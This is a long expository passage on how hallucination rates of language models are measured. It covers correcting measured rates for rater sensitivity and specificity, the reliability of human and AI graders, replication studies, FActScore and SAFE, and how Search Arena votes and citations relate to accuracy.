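true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

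The formula comes from epidemiology. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) pointed out that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave this formula to correct it. The formula works only if its denominator is above zero, meaning that raters flag hallucinated answers more often than sound ones.

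Researchers have recently used the formula to correct for mistakes by AI graders, language models that check other models' answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of answers labeled by people, then using those estimates to correct the rate for the full test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the method to a grader that decides whether points from two reviewers of a scientific paper are similar. On a sample of 164 pairs, the grader had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, and the researchers assumed both figures held across all 65,704 pairs.

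The formula also applies to human raters if someone has checked them against a better standard. Nobody has published such a check for the contractors whose labels produced OpenAI's hallucination rates of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, so the sensitivities and specificities below are illustrative.

### What the correction does to 41% and 21%

Suppose the contractors had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% for both models. The corrected rates are then:

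GPT-3: (0.41 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.31 / 0.70 = 44%

InstructGPT: (0.21 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.70 = 16%

The gap widens from 20 points to almost 29. Among 100 GPT-3 answers, about 44 would contain hallucinations. Raters would flag 35 of those and wrongly flag 6 of the other 56, for a total of 41. For InstructGPT, 8 of the 21 flags would be mistakes, so its measured rate would overstate how often it hallucinates.

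If sensitivity were only 35% for InstructGPT's answers, with everything else unchanged, its corrected rate would be 0.11 / 0.25, or 44%, and the improvement would disappear. At 30% sensitivity, InstructGPT would hallucinate more often than GPT-3.

Unequal specificity can have the same effect, for example if raters flagged some of GPT-3's answers just for failing to attempt the task. If specificity were 67% for GPT-3 and 90% for InstructGPT, with equal sensitivity, false alarms would account for most of the gap.

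| Illustrative assumption | GPT-3, true rate | InstructGPT, true rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect raters | 41% | 21% | 20 points |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% for both | 44% | 16% | 29 points |
| Same, but sensitivity 35% for InstructGPT | 44% | 44% | 0 points |
| Same, but sensitivity 30% for InstructGPT | 44% | 55% | −11 points |
| Same, but specificity 67% for GPT-3 | 17% | 16% | 1 point |

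The reported rates rule out some values of rater sensitivity and specificity. A measured rate always lies between the share of sound answers that raters flag and the share of hallucinated answers that they flag. Apart from sampling error, InstructGPT's 21% is therefore possible only if specificity was at least 79% for that model, and GPT-3's 41% only if sensitivity was at least 41%.

OpenAI's announcement also gave a rate of 7.8% for the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. A specificity of 90% would produce a rate of 10% even if the model never hallucinated, so the formula gives an impossible true rate of −3%. Specificity was probably higher than 90% for that model, and perhaps for all three. At 95% specificity and 80% sensitivity, the 41% and 21% rates become 48% and 21%, so the correction still widens the gap.

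### Equal and unequal error

When sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by a constant:

measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

With rates of 80% and 90%, the constant is 0.7. It is above zero and no more than 1 as long as raters do better than chance, so if they make errors at the same rates for both models, the gap looks smaller but the ranking stays the same. If the error rates differ between models, they can hide a difference, create one or reverse the ranking.

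Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, sets out the general condition for comparing a new version of a system with an old one. In terms of hallucination rates, it is:

measured change = (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1) × true change + change in sensitivity × new true rate + change in false alarms × (1 − new true rate)

The ranking can reverse only if the last two terms together are larger than the first and have the opposite sign. In the example where the improvement vanishes, the first term is almost zero. Sensitivity falls by 45 points and the new true rate is 44%, so the fall in sensitivity contributes 0.45 × 0.44, or about 20 points. The whole measured improvement comes from errors that raters missed.

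A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 35% is larger than any that Wen and colleagues observed. If raters instead had the task-specific question sensitivities from that study, 59% for GPT-3 and 35% for InstructGPT, with 90% specificity for both, the corrected rates would be much higher than reported, at 63% and 44%, but InstructGPT would still lead by 19 points. On these assumptions, a difference in sensitivity as large as the one in that study would not overturn OpenAI's ranking, but 21% would severely underestimate InstructGPT's rate.

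Models with similar hallucination rates are much easier to misrank. Suppose raters never flag a correct answer as a hallucination, and they measure hallucination rates of 12% for an old model and 10% for a new one. If they catch 80% of the old model's hallucinations but only 67% of the new one's, both models have a true rate of about 15%. Developers often compare successive versions that are this close.

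AI graders have ranked a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two AI graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting the results with one sensitivity and specificity for both models put Gemma even further behind, by 33.0 and 21.8 points. This correction assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for both models, so it enlarges the measured difference whether or not that difference is real.

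Li found a pattern similar to the one with human raters when AI graders judged coding agents, which fix software problems with little human help. The graders were more likely to accept a failed fix when it came from a more capable agent. In a separate test of customer service agents, one grader reversed a nine-point difference because it penalized a procedural habit that did not affect the official score.

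### The cost of correcting

A correction adds uncertainty of its own, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. Without their adjustments for small samples, and with hallucinated answers as the ones to detect, it is:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the measured rate on n answers, t is the corrected rate, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. Experts checked m₁ hallucinated answers and m₀ sound ones to estimate s and c.

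This example assumes 377 answers per model, one of the possible sizes of OpenAI's test, and that experts checked 50 hallucinated and 50 sound answers from each model. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, both corrected rates would have a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with 4 or 5 points for the uncorrected rates. If sensitivity for InstructGPT were 35%, the margin on its corrected rate of 44% would be about 34 points. The formula can't recover much information from poor raters' judgments, though it can show that they have made a result unreliable.

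Other uses of the formula have had the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether models that recommend products keep to a given catalog. On Amazon products, the correction changed the rates but not the order of the catalogs. On a film dataset, specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI grader that flagged nothing in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When a grader flags nothing, the formula can't give a corrected rate above zero, however many defects there are.

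### Finding out whether raters' errors were equal

An evaluator can test whether raters are equally accurate on two models' answers by planting known mistakes. The evaluator could take sound answers from each model, change one fact in each while leaving the rest of the model's prose intact, mix them with ordinary answers and count how many of the changes raters catch. If raters caught 80% of the changes in GPT-3's answers and 50% in InstructGPT's, the evaluator would know that style was affecting the comparison. Raters' judgments of unaltered sound answers would give the specificity for each model.

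Seeded errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes itself. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on programs from their own trained model. Li argues that reusing a fixed set of labelled answers can show whether a grader has changed, but not whether the grader is accurate on a new model's answers.

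Expert re-checks avoid this problem because they use each model's real errors. Experts with enough time would grade a random sample of answers from both models, preferably to the same prompts, without seeing the original flags or knowing which model wrote each answer. The sample has to include answers that raters did not flag, because checking only flagged answers would reveal false alarms but not the hallucinations that raters missed.

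For InstructGPT, a small sample could separate the two main cases in the table. If sensitivity was 80%, about 4% of its unflagged answers would contain hallucinations, so experts who re-checked 50 of them should find about 2. If sensitivity was 35%, about 36% would contain hallucinations, and the experts should find about 18. Re-checking 50 flagged answers would be far less informative, because the experts should find about 30 real hallucinations in the first case and 37 in the second.

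A precise estimate takes more work. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with error rates of 10% and 30%, a 95% interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled answers, even with an unlimited number of test answers. Those labels can't safely be reused for the next model. When Li used error rates measured on older coding agents to correct results for their successors, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

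## Repeating human evaluations and checking the raters

The best available evidence about how accurate OpenAI's 2022 contractors were comes from studies of other raters. Some researchers have repeated an evaluation with new raters to see whether the result holds, and others have compared raters' labels with a more thorough check of the same facts.

### One evaluation, repeated three years later

Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) repeated a 2022 evaluation of computer-written scientific definitions in *ReproHum #0033-05*, a paper for that year's GEM workshop on evaluating generated text. In the original study, August, Reinecke and Smith chose 50 terms at random. Three systems each wrote a simple and a technical definition of every term, for a total of 300. Two raters judged whether each definition contained factually incorrect information and, if so, scored the severity from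 1 to 4.

For the repeat, two new raters answered the same questions about the same 300 definitions. Florescu and colleagues modelled the instructions and examples on the originals and rebuilt the rating website from screenshots. The main difference was that the original pair included a trained annotator with expertise in language processing, while the new raters were doctoral students in psychology who spoke English fluently as a second language.

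Agreement on whether a definition contained an error fell from 0.59 to 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Agreement on severity fell further, from 0.55 to 0.13. The table shows the share of each system's definitions that raters flagged as inaccurate.

| System | Both raters, 2022 | Both raters, 2025 | At least one rater, 2022 | At least one rater, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
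| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% | 38% | 78% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 52% | 78% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 86% | 78% |

In 2022, the raters jointly flagged four times as many of DExperts' definitions as of the SVM reranker's, a gap of 51 points. In the repeat, the second pair of raters jointly flagged more of the SVM reranker's definitions, by 3 points. Both pairs read the same text, so a different sample of prompts can't explain the change.

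Florescu and colleagues' own figures contradict their conclusion that the general trends were "broadly maintained". *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) compared the systems two at a time. When an error counted only if both raters flagged it, only one of the three comparisons matched the earlier result. When one flag was enough, all three systems tied, so none of the comparisons matched.

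This was hard to see from the agreement figures. The two original raters gave the same yes/no answer for about 80% of definitions, and the new raters did so for 76%. Each pair can agree fairly well and still apply a different standard from the other. The new raters said they had trouble with incomplete definitions and slight inaccuracies. If they marked vague definitions as wrong and the original raters didn't, the two pairs were measuring different things.

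Florescu and colleagues also asked subject experts to judge some of the definitions. Two medical students both flagged 58.6% of the 174 medical definitions, and two physics experts both flagged 92.9% of the 42 physics ones. Those 141 definitions mean that at least 47% of the full set of 300 had errors, by the experts' judgment. The original raters had jointly flagged about 40%, so they probably missed some errors. Florescu and colleagues didn't publish the experts' flags by system, so the flags can't be used to tell which system was most accurate.

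The experts agreed with each other more than the psychologists did, with an alpha of 0.68 for medicine and 0.79 for physics. The physics figure is sensitive to a single rating. The percentages imply that the two raters disagreed about one definition and both passed only two. If one rater had flagged one of those two, alpha would have dropped to 0.48.

There were also only two raters, so each person's habits would have affected the results more than in a team as large as OpenAI's. But a habit that all of OpenAI's contractors shared, perhaps from their training or instructions, would not average out.

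### How few evaluations anyone can repeat

Other repeats have matched the original results more closely. Two teams had earlier repeated the fluency ratings from the same 2022 study and found that the systems compared with one another much as they had in the original. In the 2025 round, new raters reproduced the full ranking of four systems that summarize text across languages, and the ranking of three sources of questions about children's stories. But in a test of whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning, only 6 of 15 comparisons between systems were reproduced, and the system with the highest original score came last.

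*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 116 language-processing papers with human evaluations and estimated that public information was enough to repeat about 5% of them. With help from the original researchers, the estimate rose to about 20%. In a closer check of 26 randomly sampled experiments, the number of raters was clear in 14, the instructions in 3, and whether raters had a training session in 1.

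Some experiments also contain mistakes that a repeat would copy. In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz describe flaws in every experiment they selected for repetition. These included loading the wrong systems' outputs, excluding participants without a rule set in advance, and reporting incorrect numbers.

### How the question changes the labels

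The same raters can judge answers differently when the task changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers in two ways. The students scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better answer in each pair. Two students judged each pair.

Students agreed on which answer was better about as much when they scored answers separately (kappa 0.38) as when they chose between them directly (kappa 0.40). But a student's direct choice matched the preference implied by that student's own scores only 60% of the time. Only about a quarter of the strongly disputed cases were strongly disputed in both formats. The students were judging overall quality, which the researchers deliberately left undefined, so a narrower question about false statements might produce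 more consistent answers.

The clearest evidence on how the wording of instructions affects hallucination labels comes from AI graders, whose instructions researchers can change while keeping everything else fixed. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) gathered 900 answers from three small models to open-domain questions with short reference answers. A person labelled every answer for factual correctness, and seven AI graders then labelled the same answers under different instructions.

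One instruction applied a closed-domain standard, with the reference answer as the source. Another told the grader to flag only contradictions and false claims. The table shows the percentage of one model's answers that four of the graders each flagged. The human rater flagged 51.0%.

| Grader | Closed-domain wording | Factual-correctness wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 53.7% |
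| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3% | 12.7% |

Under the first wording, GPT-5.4 flagged almost everything, because most answers added detail that a short reference answer lacked. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied the same instruction more loosely. The smallest of the four graders flagged too few answers when the wording changed. People may be less literal than GPT-5.4, but raters told only to look for "made-up" details must also decide whether to flag added details that are true, and two careful raters could easily decide differently.

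### Checking an answer statement by statement

FActScore, the statement-by-statement check against Wikipedia by Min and colleagues, leaves less to the rater's interpretation. For example, one sentence listing the singer Ylona Garcia's television appearances became eight statements. Raters found Wikipedia support for four and none for two, which claimed she had appeared in particular shows. They marked the other two irrelevant because these said only that those shows were TV shows, which was true but mattered only if Garcia had appeared in them. Leaving those out, the sentence scored 4 out of 6, or 67%.

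The raters were freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills and had passed a two-hour qualification test. They earned $15 to $25 an hour. Two raters labelled each statement in a tenth of the material, and how often they agreed varied with the system that had written the biographies.

| System | Average FActScore | Agreement between raters | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 96% | 0.93 |
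| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90% | 0.82 |
| PerplexityAI, which searches the web | 71.5% | 88% | 0.73 |

The kappas are estimates based on the overall share of each label. They are far higher than those for whole answers in most of the studies above, which suggests that small statements and a fixed source make raters more consistent. But agreement was lowest for PerplexityAI, the most accurate system. Raters disagreed on 12% of its statements, about as many as they labelled unsupported (11%).

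Only 21% of the raters' disagreements came from plain mistakes. Most of the rest were about statements that reasonable people could judge either way. For example, raters disagreed about whether producing one music video made the actor Chadwick Boseman a producer.

Splitting a text into claims also takes judgment. Annotators merged some of the language model's draft statements in 34% of cases and split some further in 18%. These decisions affect a claim-level rate, because a false sentence split into three false statements counts three times. In *VERISCORE* (2024), three annotators compared the paper's splitting method with that of SAFE, an automatic fact-checking system from Google DeepMind, and preferred SAFE's version in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

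### A searching model against human raters

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), is better known for a comparison with people. A language model splits an answer into statements, rewrites each one to make sense alone, and discards those it classifies as irrelevant. It then runs several Google searches on each remaining statement and checks whether the results support it.

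Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 statements that people had already labeled. SAFE agreed with the human labels 72% of the time, according to VentureBeat. (OpenAI later reported a similar rate, 75%, between its own grader and people.) Wei and colleagues then sampled 100 of the disagreements, looked up the facts themselves and found that SAFE was right in 76 of them. They described its performance as "superhuman".

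If the labels were correct whenever SAFE and the raters agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the raters at most 79%. SAFE was right in 76% of the 100 sampled disagreements, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance can't explain its lead. The assumption about the 72% of statements where they agreed is weaker, because Wei and colleagues didn't sample them, and both SAFE and the raters could have been wrong about some.

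Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. That doesn't describe these raters well, because the labels came from Min and colleagues' FActScore project, whose fact-checkers had been tested. A more serious problem is that the raters had to judge statements against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements searched the web. A rater who correctly reported that Wikipedia did not support a true statement would be marked wrong.

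Min and colleagues' data give some idea of how much this rule mattered. They took 30 statements about little-known people that raters had labelled unsupported, searched the whole web for support, and found it for 3. On average, raters labelled about 27% of statements unsupported. If one in ten of those was true, the Wikipedia rule would have made raters wrong on about 3% of all statements, while SAFE was right and the raters wrong on about 21%. Even allowing for the small sample, the rule would explain no more than about 7 of those 21 percentage points.

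The "irrelevant" label could explain more of the disagreement between SAFE and the raters. Raters gave this label to about 12% of statements on average, including true ones such as those about the TV shows. If SAFE marked many of these statements as supported, it disagreed with the raters about labeling rules rather than facts. Much of SAFE's advantage, though probably not all of it, could therefore come from following different rules.

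The people who settled the disagreements had also built SAFE, so an independent test is useful. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three annotators with full internet access checked 786 statements from biographies. SAFE matched their majority verdict 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the automated version of FActScore, which relies on a single Wikipedia page.

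The three annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, a version of kappa for more than two raters. If they chose between two labels, pairs of them must have agreed on at least 88% of statements on average. These annotators, who could search the web, therefore agreed with one another more often than SAFE agreed with their majority. SAFE may well have been more accurate than the raters who were limited to Wikipedia, but this result is no evidence that it was better than people with the same access to the web.

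Zhao and colleagues' system, BAFE, did better than SAFE, matching the majority 89.3% of the time. BAFE checks Wikipedia first and runs one web search if it finds no support there. Zhao and colleagues think SAFE's five searches per statement sometimes returned distracting or repetitive results. Language models have improved greatly since, so neither figure shows what a current model could do.

Predicting professional fact-checkers' ratings would be a harder test than deciding whether a source supports a short statement. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an evaluation of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each claim had received. In politics, the line between neighboring ratings can be a matter of opinion.

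### Time and expertise

Raters often spend very little time checking a fact. The two psychologists who repeated the definitions study each took about three of the six hours allowed, or 36 seconds per definition, and only sometimes searched the internet. At the FActScore project's hourly rate, $4 per biography pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work, or about 17 to 28 seconds per statement, minus any time spent splitting the text. SAFE took nearly 29 minutes per answer in Zhao and colleagues' test. It may have outperformed the raters partly because it ran more searches.

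Finding raters with the right expertise gets harder as chatbots answer questions on more subjects. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), on the Guardian's reporting about the people who rate Google's AI, describes thousands of workers, hired through outside firms, correcting answers in fields such as medicine, architecture and astrophysics. OpenAI's 2022 contractors could generally skip questions outside their expertise, but a company checking its chatbot's medical advice can't let every rater skip the medical questions.

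The expert ratings of scientific definitions suggest that knowing the subject helps raters agree on whether there is an error. It helped less with rating severity, where alpha was 0.51 for the medical students and 0.37 for the physicists. One medical student said that medical information should be complete and very precise, so experts may also be stricter than the ordinary users an evaluation is meant to represent.

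### Disagreement among experts

Experts don't always know the answer either. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts reviewed labels for hallucinations in medical text and indicated in 12% of their decisions that they needed information beyond what they already knew. A separate group of fact-checkers gave a first judgment and then looked for evidence, which rarely changed their minds about whether there was an error. Their first judgments may have been good, but people also tend to stand by a verdict they have already given, and the paper notes that the procedure itself could have produced this result.

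Agreement is much higher when raters have a verified answer to compare with. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators used verified answers and supporting evidence to label answers from 17 models, and their kappas ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. They also had a clear rule for uncertainty, which counted a wrong answer that expressed doubt as an error but not a hallucination. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, experts and reviewers had a kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination and 0.80 on the exact type of hallucination. The reviewers were checking labels the experts had already assigned, which probably made agreement easier.

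These high figures show that people can consistently compare an answer with a key, but not that they could find the facts without one. There is usually no key when a chatbot answers a new question from a user. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, raters started with a short reference answer but sometimes had to consult other sources. Their kappa was 0.81, which means they disagreed on roughly one answer in ten.

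Some disagreements have no clear resolution. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a search for bad labels in fact-checking benchmarks. An automatic system flagged suspicious cases, and five of the researchers reviewed them by hand. They corrected outright errors and set aside 159 examples as ambiguous. If raters have to answer yes or no on such cases, their answers partly reflect their own temperament.

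### Raters who see a chatbot's opinion

Raters who lack time or knowledge could ask a chatbot whether an answer is accurate. Their labels would then no longer be independent human checks, and comparing them with AI graders' labels would make both look more reliable than they are.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, give an idea of how much a model's opinion might influence reviewers. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find hallucinations in news summaries that experts had already labelled. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. They took all 41 such cases from one dataset and the first 100 of 242 from another. The reviewers saw the original label, each model's explanation and the exact words each model objected to.

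When both models disagreed with the original label, the final verdict favored the models 71% of the time in the first dataset and 87% in the second. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the original labels were wrong. They may be right, since a reviewer who sees the disputed words can go straight to the relevant part of the article. But the models had given reasons and the original experts had not, so the reviewers saw arguments for only one side, as Wen and colleagues' raters did.

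The procedure for breaking ties also favored the models. The two reviewers agreed on 88% of cases in the first dataset and 83% in the second, and discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, the final label was the majority of five: the original label, the two models' labels and the two reviewers' labels. Whenever both models' labels differed from the original and the reviewers were split, the models' label was therefore chosen by three votes to two.

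## User votes on answers with citations

Search Arena is a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous AI models that can search the web. The users then read the answers side by side and vote. Paid raters, by contrast, usually judge answers to questions that someone else asked. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) released 24,069 conversations from the site and 12,652 votes, collected over seven weeks in spring 2025. The answers usually link to web pages, so a voter who doubts a statement can check it.

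The conversations came from 11,650 users in 136 countries, and 58% of the prompts were in English. GPT-4.1 sorted the prompts by purpose. Only 19.3% asked for a specific fact, such as who invented lambda calculus. The rest asked for things like summaries, analysis, product recommendations and step-by-step help. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) counts 366,087 citations in the same dataset, or about 15 per conversation, so checking every source would take a voter a long time.

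Voters can choose either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. As in other side-by-side evaluations, a vote does not identify a hallucination.

### How votes become a ranking

Miroyan and colleagues ranked the models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for comparing things in pairs. It gives each AI model a rating, R, and assumes that the chance of winning a vote depends only on the gap between two ratings. The site uses the same scale as the Elo system for chess players:

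probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

The site calculates the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. It can then compare two models that have rarely been paired directly by using their results against the same opponents.

For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rating of 1150.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4o with search had 999.2, a gap of 151.4 points. Since 10^(−151.4/400) is about 0.42, Gemini should win 1 / 1.42, or about 70%, of the decisive votes between them. OpenAI used the same formula to train InstructGPT's reward model, but on a scale where one point of reward equals about 174 rating points.

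A single rating can hide differences between kinds of request. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, set to retrieve more web content than usual, was level with Gemini 2.5 Pro on requests for analysis, advice and creative writing, but 46 points behind on requests for facts and summaries of facts.

Ratings are also a weak indicator of accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues tested the models on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. The table compares each model's accuracy with its share of the votes.

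| Model, with web search | Votes won, all prompts | Votes won, factual prompts | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 68.3% | 90.6% |
| Sonar Pro, high search setting | 63.7% | 59.9% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7% | 42.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.3% | 30.3% | 91.2% |

GPT-4o mini was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA but won fewer than half as many votes. SimpleQA was too easy to separate models that could search the web, and the models may have differed more on the voters' own questions. Still, a developer could not infer from these votes that GPT-4o mini hallucinated more.

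### Do citations win votes?

To find out what voters liked, the researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model. For citations, the extended formula is:

log odds that A wins = (rating of A − rating of B) + β × (citations in A − citations in B)

The differences in citations and length are both rescaled. A positive β means that answers with more citations win more often than the ratings alone would predict. The estimate was 0.209 for citations and 0.334 for length. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer with a one-standard-deviation lead in citations would win an otherwise even match 55% of the time, compared with 58% for the same lead in length.

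Miroyan and colleagues then examined whether the citations supported the claims they were attached to. For about 800 conversations, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. Supporting citations had a β of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters seemed to reward both about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

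This does not prove that irrelevant citations win votes, because thorough answers tend to have more citations of every kind, and voters may have been rewarding thoroughness. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false. The researchers found that some of these citations were to loosely related pages, while others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond the source.

A randomized experiment gives better evidence that citations themselves increase trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. The software added the citations after the chatbot had written its answer, so they could not have made the answer more accurate. For some participants, the citations were irrelevant links taken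 from other people's questions.

In Ding and colleagues' study, citations increased trust even when they were random, although relevant ones increased it more. Five citations increased trust no more than one did, which seems to conflict with the Search Arena result. This may be because Search Arena users see two answers together and can easily notice which has more links, whereas participants in Ding and colleagues' study saw one answer at a time.

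How often a model cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that, on news questions, GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was 85.0% accurate. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of the models tested, in 84.7% of its answers, but was 93.7% accurate.

Voters respond to more than the links. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in the site's general chatbot section, and hid the citations. Users had no clear preference overall, but preferred the version with search when they asked for a specific fact.

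### How often people open the sources

Citations can help people catch errors only if people look at them, which they rarely do. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it. They did so for 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and 58% of participants never did. They had less trust in the answers whose citations they checked. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Checking a bad citation may therefore cancel the trust it adds, but people who already doubt an answer are probably more likely to check.

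Clicks are even rarer in ordinary web searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a month of browsing by 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI-written summary above its search results, people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits. The researchers recorded at most three sources per summary, so they may have missed some clicks. People searching for their own purposes also have no particular reason to evaluate the summary.

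People who are asked to judge an answer's accuracy do not necessarily check its references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. The study is very small, but it is closer to an evaluation than the Google data are.

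People report more checking than these studies observed. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, most of whom said they verified answers at least some of the time. The surveys covered different people and products than the studies did, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much people exaggerate.

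Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people and found that showing sources or confidence labels had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed. The effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct, which Search Arena users aren't told before they vote.

### Voters compared with paid contractors

Unlike OpenAI's contractors, who had to guess what a question meant, Search Arena voters know what they meant by their own questions. A voter who asks for a laptop recommendation can tell immediately whether the suggested laptop is over budget or the wrong kind of machine.

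People often ask a question because they don't know the answer. They can judge whether a reply is relevant and clear, but may not know that a date in it is wrong. Contractors may not know either, but an evaluator can train them, pay them to look things up, and have several of them rate the same answer. Search Arena voters don't have to check anything, and confident wording may influence them as it did Hosking and colleagues' paid raters.

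Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons, mainly to check that users were not voting at random. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, a kappa of about 0.36. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the experts did not know exactly what each user wanted. The agreement rate does not measure how often either group noticed false statements.

Users also choose whether to vote, and about half of the conversations have no vote. If people are more likely to vote when one answer is obviously better, votes will underrepresent cases where the answers look equally good but one contains a subtle fabrication. Technology comparisons were the most common topic, at 22% of English prompts, and the largest groups of users were in the United States (18.7%) and Russia (9.9%).

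The main practical advantage of voting is scale. Contractors for OpenAI's WebGPT, an earlier system that searched the web, took about 10 minutes to compare two answers carefully. At that pace, 12,652 comparisons would take about 2,100 hours.

### Quotations that raters can check

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to use a simple text browser. The model could search Bing, follow links and copy extracts from pages, and then wrote an answer based on those extracts. Raters were given the extracts, so they didn't have to find the relevant passage themselves, as they would with only a link.

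Contractors read each answer alongside its extracts. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and then chose the better answer. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it up or it was common knowledge. The researchers thought independent research would be difficult and subjective, so they did not require contractors to do it. For most of the project, the detailed steps were optional in 90% of comparisons.

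Nakano and colleagues expected references to make judgments more consistent. Their contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about as often, but they judged answers to a much wider range of prompts, so the comparison does not show whether the references helped. The WebGPT contractors also had difficulty spotting subtle hallucinations, so Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether WebGPT produced fewer of them than GPT-3.

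DeepMind's GopherCite made answers easier to check. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained the model to give a short answer followed by a quotation from a page found through Google. The software let the model quote only text that appeared word for word in the page, so it could not make up a quotation.

Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. With the best settings, most raters said yes to both for 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that needed an explanation.

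The best argument for showing raters evidence comes from a set of controls. Menick and colleagues paired the same human-written reference answers with different Wikipedia passages.

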